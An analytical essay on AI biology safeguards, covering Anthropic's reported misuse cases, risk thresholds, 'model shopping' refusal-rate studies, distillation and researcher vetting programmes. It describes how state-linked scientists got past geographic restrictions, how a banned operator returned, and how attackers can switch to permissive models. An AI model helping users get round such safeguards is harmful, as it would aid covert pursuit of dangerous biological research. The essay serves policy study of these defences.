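The chikungunya proposal described gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. It appeared to come from civilian scientists, but the work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

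Anthropic doesn't know what any of these projects were for. It calls the people involved working scientists and writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm". According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not say whether the research was meant to be weaponised, but it found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, made a stronger claim than Anthropic, telling the newspaper that the findings were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking advanced AI.

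All the users had evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions, but this is weak evidence about their motives, because a cancer researcher in the same country would have to do the same to use Claude. Anthropic cites that evasion as its reason for banning the accounts in the venom and toxin cases. The toxin researcher also asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports, which is more suspicious, though scientists have other reasons for secrecy. Outsiders can't investigate further because Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions.

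The newspaper's headline fits only the first two cases, which are also the most worrying because the research in both could make viruses more dangerous. Anthropic found both in May 2026, before the broad block existed, so they show that the older, narrower classifiers could keep this kind of work away from its stronger models. The bird flu researcher had to use weaker models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help.

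The other three cases are better evidence of a gap. The older classifiers let this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The block on Fable 5 covers this work, but it would also stop the medical research in these projects. The venom researcher's stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, and captopril began with similar work. If the poxvirus researcher had asked Fable 5 for help, the classifier would have sent the request to Opus 5, the model that wrote the application.

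Anthropic chose these as its most notable cases, so they can't show how common such work is. In a separate sweep of 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The company says its evidence doesn't show that Claude is bringing a biological threat closer. The evidence does show that state-linked scientists want these models and will work around restrictions to get them. That justifies guarding the most dangerous research but doesn't establish that blocking nearly all of biology was necessary. Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone can't solve the problem, and that safe access also requires knowing who the user is.

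### Who decides that the risk is high enough

Anthropic designed the thresholds, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results. Outside organisations graded some exercises, but the September system card reports no independent assessment of the biological risk as a whole. It does cite an outside evaluator, METR, on automated AI research.

The expert panels were also small and divided. In that card, Anthropic reports that two chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third chemist gave it zero. Biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4, and those who had tested both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5. With panels this small, replacing one reviewer could noticeably change the results. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the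 most powerful models for serious national security risks.

Anthropic loses business when it blocks paying customers, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger and more reason to underestimate it. That makes the finding more credible only in general. It doesn't establish whether the block should cover toxicology or how long it should last.

Anthropic's justification has also changed. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require it. In August 2026 it wrote that its assessments "show" that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift. A company that merely can't rule out danger should relax its safeguards once better tests come back clean, but one with a positive finding has reason to keep them until it has something better. Yet in its September threat report, Anthropic returned to the older reasoning, saying that it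 can no longer assure people that its models are safe and that it acted "out of an abundance of caution". Both positions can hold if the company is confident that the model speeds up experts but unsure whether it can replace them, though readers have to work this out for themselves.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the thresholds themselves are flawed because no company can ethically test whether its model helps someone build a working weapon from start to finish. Evaluators can always point to a missing step and conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic did so for CB-2, then chose to add safeguards anyway. The essay proposes earlier warning levels based on things companies can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how much a human has to correct. Companies would commit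 in advance to a response for each level. They could use the same approach to tell biologists what evidence would get a block lifted, which the August post doesn't do.

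## Whether blocked researchers switch models, and whether vetting can replace blocking

Much of the dispute comes down to one comparison. Blocking a type of request makes sense when

chance the request is harmful × harm × uplift removed > chance it is harmless × benefit lost

The last term on each side is the loss that remains after a blocked user turns to the next best source. The uplift removed is the help an attacker still loses, and the benefit lost is what an honest researcher still loses.

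Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, one blocked answer lowers its chance of success by one in a million, and a researcher loses $100 of work at each block. Blocking a harmful request then prevents $1 million of expected damage, so blocking is worthwhile if more than about one request in 10,000 is harmful. If a fallback model recovers nine-tenths of the researcher's benefit, the loss drops to $10 and the threshold falls to one in 100,000. But if the fallback also gives the attacker nine-tenths of the help, the threshold returns to one in 10,000.

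A rival company's model or an open-weight model has the same effect as a fallback. If it serves attackers and researchers equally well, it reduces both the harm the block prevents and the loss it causes researchers, without changing the break-even point. Critics therefore can't fully maintain both that the block is useless against attackers and that it seriously hurts researchers, because models good enough to make it useless would also spare most researchers a serious loss. With a perfect substitute, the block's only effect would be to interrupt researchers' work and add to their bills, which does count against it.

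The block looks much worse if the alternative model suits attackers better than researchers. That could easily happen, because a hospital, for example, may forbid its scientists to put patient data into an unfamiliar chatbot, a rule that wouldn't bind an attacker.

### Do honest researchers leave?

The switching argument has four steps: a classifier blocks a user, the user leaves, another model is good enough for the job, and that model has weaker safeguards or less monitoring. For honest researchers, the uncertain step is whether they leave. Weidener and colleagues describe the vaccine researcher in Nigeria who finished the Lassa design with another company's model, but that is one person. Anthropic's logs could show whether accounts become inactive after repeated blocks but not where their owners went, so a survey of scientists would be more useful.

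Researchers do have a reason to leave. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which models carry out scientific research tasks on their own:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 75.3% |
| Fable 5.2, safeguards on | 74.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 68.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 64.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 58.7% |

The safeguards lowered Fable's score by only 0.7 points over the whole test, either because few tasks trigger them or because the fallback model does well on the tasks that do. For a researcher whose requests all fall back, the relevant score is the one for Opus 5.5, further down the table, and both rivals beat it. In September Anthropic put the standard error on this test at roughly four points per model, so the nine-point gap between Astra and Opus is weak evidence at best. In protein design a researcher would have less to gain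 by leaving, since Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, though Anthropic ran that test with Opus's safeguards off.

Switching to a rival model only helps a blocked researcher if that model answers. OpenAI also restricts biology requests, so a researcher who switches may run into a different classifier. If the rival does answer, the switch does little direct harm to public safety, because an honest user is harmless on any model. Anthropic loses a customer, and the block harms the researcher less than it would if no other model answered.

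### Does the block stop attackers?

Marshall and colleagues argue that malicious users can get around one company's strict policy by switching to another model, which they call "model shopping". This takes no technical skill, only the knowledge that other models exist. They gave BioTIER's 398 restricted prompts to 52 models, and the most permissive, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379. Five other models together answered only nine of the remaining prompts, so an attacker would have little need to try more than one model.

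The other open-weight models refused more, but none refused half of the prompts. GPT-oss 120B came closest, at 47.1%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused fewer than 30%. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95%, but an attacker might not need another company's model, because Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% and Sonnet 4 only 28.1%. These two models helped the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September threat report.

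Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive reply, whether or not it was correct, so their figures don't show how often the models helped. They describe the figures as an upper limit on access to information. They also cite a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models produced no statistically significant overall improvement in novices' performance on laboratory tasks relevant to virology. The trial could have missed a real effect because so many participants failed to complete the work, with or without AI, and there were signs of improvement on some steps. The result is still a reason to doubt that a permissive older model can replace Fable.

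The comparison among leading closed models is more troubling for defenders of the block, because these models are closer in ability. In July the researchers retested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one of the four answered about 60% of the restricted prompts, and Opus answered none that the other three all refused. By this measure, Opus's extra refusals denied an attacker with subscriptions to all four models only the prompts that the other three also refused.

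But the other companies can watch for misuse and close accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do once someone has downloaded it. These companies' policies also change quickly. Between May and July, Gemini's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Figures from July may therefore be a poor guide to an attacker's options in December.

Marshall and colleagues want companies to agree on a minimum standard, so that every leading model refuses the same narrow set of dangerous requests and an attacker gains nothing by switching between them. They acknowledge that a common standard can produce common blind spots. Most of the 52 models already share one, since they answered every prompt on one of the restricted themes, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons. A shared standard also wouldn't affect open-weight models already in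 circulation.

### What a few months' lead is worth

Defenders of the block can reply that it works as long as the best model is ahead. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Fable 5 came out in June, so by that estimate open models would match it by about October. If so, blocking biology on Fable 5 now achieves little, and the case for blocking has to rest on later models. But the estimate covers general ability, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

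Models also improve a lot in four months at the current pace. Fable 5 scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 reached 52.6% in September, and Fable 5.2 reached 74.6% in November. An attacker using a model four months behind could therefore have a much less capable one, at least for research that consists of long computing tasks. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models that score higher give more help with a weapon.

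The lead may shrink if others copy the model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says people often do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. The copied abilities can reappear in a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic made distillation harder with Fable 5.1, partly by stopping new developer accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Blocking biology requests also helps, because developers can't train on answers Fable doesn't give.

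Delay helps only if someone uses the time. Four months is enough for work like Anthropic's narrower classifier, which took 59 days to produce, but probably not for changing laws or closing the gaps in DNA screening that Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists among the weaknesses in current protection. A lead renewed with each model would give more time, but only if every new model launches with working safeguards.

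### How the access programmes work

Vetting acts on a different part of the rule, the chance that a given request is harmful. It lowers that chance by finding out who is asking, and it doesn't change the model's abilities.

Anthropic was slow to offer this to biologists. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, it said it intended to widen access "soon" through a trusted access programme. On 27 August, 79 days after the launch, it announced that it had enrolled the first life-science participants, in partnership with the US government. In September the company named the scheme the Life Sciences Verification Program, and IntuitionLabs described it as invite-only. By November researchers could apply, and the programme covered the new Mythos 5.2.

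A successful applicant gets a model with different biology safeguards. Anthropic describes those on Mythos 5.1 as designed for professional research and development, and all the other safeguards stay in place. A vetted virologist should therefore get much more help with virology but no extra help with cybersecurity, for which Anthropic runs a separate programme.

Anthropic also monitors Mythos users for misuse after approving them, and by default they must accept 30 days of data storage for this purpose. That could exclude organisations with strict rules about confidential data. Anthropic plans to solve this problem with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on records held in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible customers in the cybersecurity programme can keep an existing no-storage agreement when they use Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic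 mentions no such exception for life scientists.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that access to Mythos 5 was limited to selected US organisations after a US government review. Export controls also made the model unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations once the government approved. A laboratory planning a long project around Mythos has to allow for another interruption, which neither it nor Anthropic would control.

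OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to fewer kinds of applicant. It is for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company, which apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. Accepted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. The company admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

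### Who is left out

An independent researcher with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription has no account representative and so can't use OpenAI's route. It is less clear whether Anthropic gives individuals access. In September Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was for vetted "individuals and organizations", but in November it described Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations, while inviting life-science researchers to apply. A biologist who is between jobs or works alone might reasonably be unsure whether applying is worthwhile.

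Location excluded far more people, at least at first. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add partners in the US and abroad. The vaccine researcher in Nigeria could not have used it, despite working on a disease that threatens people there and gets little attention from the drug industry elsewhere.

Anthropic checks the credentials of scientists around the world for another purpose. In August it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and nonprofit laboratories. The head of a laboratory fills in a verification form and can then add the rest of the group. *Claude Team plan for scientists* sets a minimum of one seat, so even a tiny laboratory qualifies. But passing this check doesn't give scientists access to the blocked biology. Keeping the block is sensible for work that could make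 a virus more dangerous, since running a laboratory is little evidence of good security. It is harder to justify for routine drug design, where a light check might be enough for the benefits of access to outweigh the risks.

Waiting for access also sets researchers back. Anthropic released three generations of Fable and Mythos in just over five months, so a biologist who waited from June until November for a chance to apply missed the first two. Meanwhile, they could use Opus or stop using Anthropic's models.

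### What credentials can't show

Imperfect vetting can be enough to justify lifting a block. In the earlier invented example, blocking was worthwhile when more than one request in 10,000 was harmful. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests about some area of virology is harmful when anyone can ask. If vetting keeps out 95% of attackers and admits every honest scientist, the rate of harmful requests among vetted users falls to about one in 20,000, and the company should answer them. If vetting keeps out only 80% of attackers, the rate is about one in 5,000 and the block should stay.

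The example assumes that attackers who pass vetting are no more dangerous than those who fail, which is probably wrong. A novice with no institution is easy to turn away, but a skilled scientist in a state weapons programme may have a doctorate, a real laboratory and a plausible medical project. Anthropic added its broad block on Fable 5 mainly because the model might speed up expert teams, and credential checks are worst at catching such people. The September misuse cases also involved working scientists.

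But those cases don't show that vetting would have failed. The users reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so a programme limited to known US organisations would have rejected them unless they borrowed or faked an identity. Marshall and colleagues list credential sharing and spoofing among the obstacles to vetting. They add that institutions differ in how well they oversee research, and that confirming someone's identity is much easier than confirming their intent.

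They propose opening only dual-use research to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and keeping the most dangerous knowledge blocked for everyone except a few specially vetted people who test the safeguards. A company could also keep tighter limits on the pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, even for verified scientists. This seems the most workable arrangement, and both companies' programmes roughly follow it. Vetting then replaces blocking only for dual-use research, and only for people who can get vetted.

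Monitoring can catch some of what credential checks miss, because a project that looks harmless on an application form may look different after a month of requests. Anthropic found its September cases by examining how people used Claude, and it can't do that for someone who has moved to a downloaded model. The best argument for making access programmes quick and broad is that they keep scientists who might otherwise give up and leave where the company can monitor them. Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the September cases and that no legal guardrails exist against such misuse, so an applicant whom one company rejects can try another that asks fewer questions.
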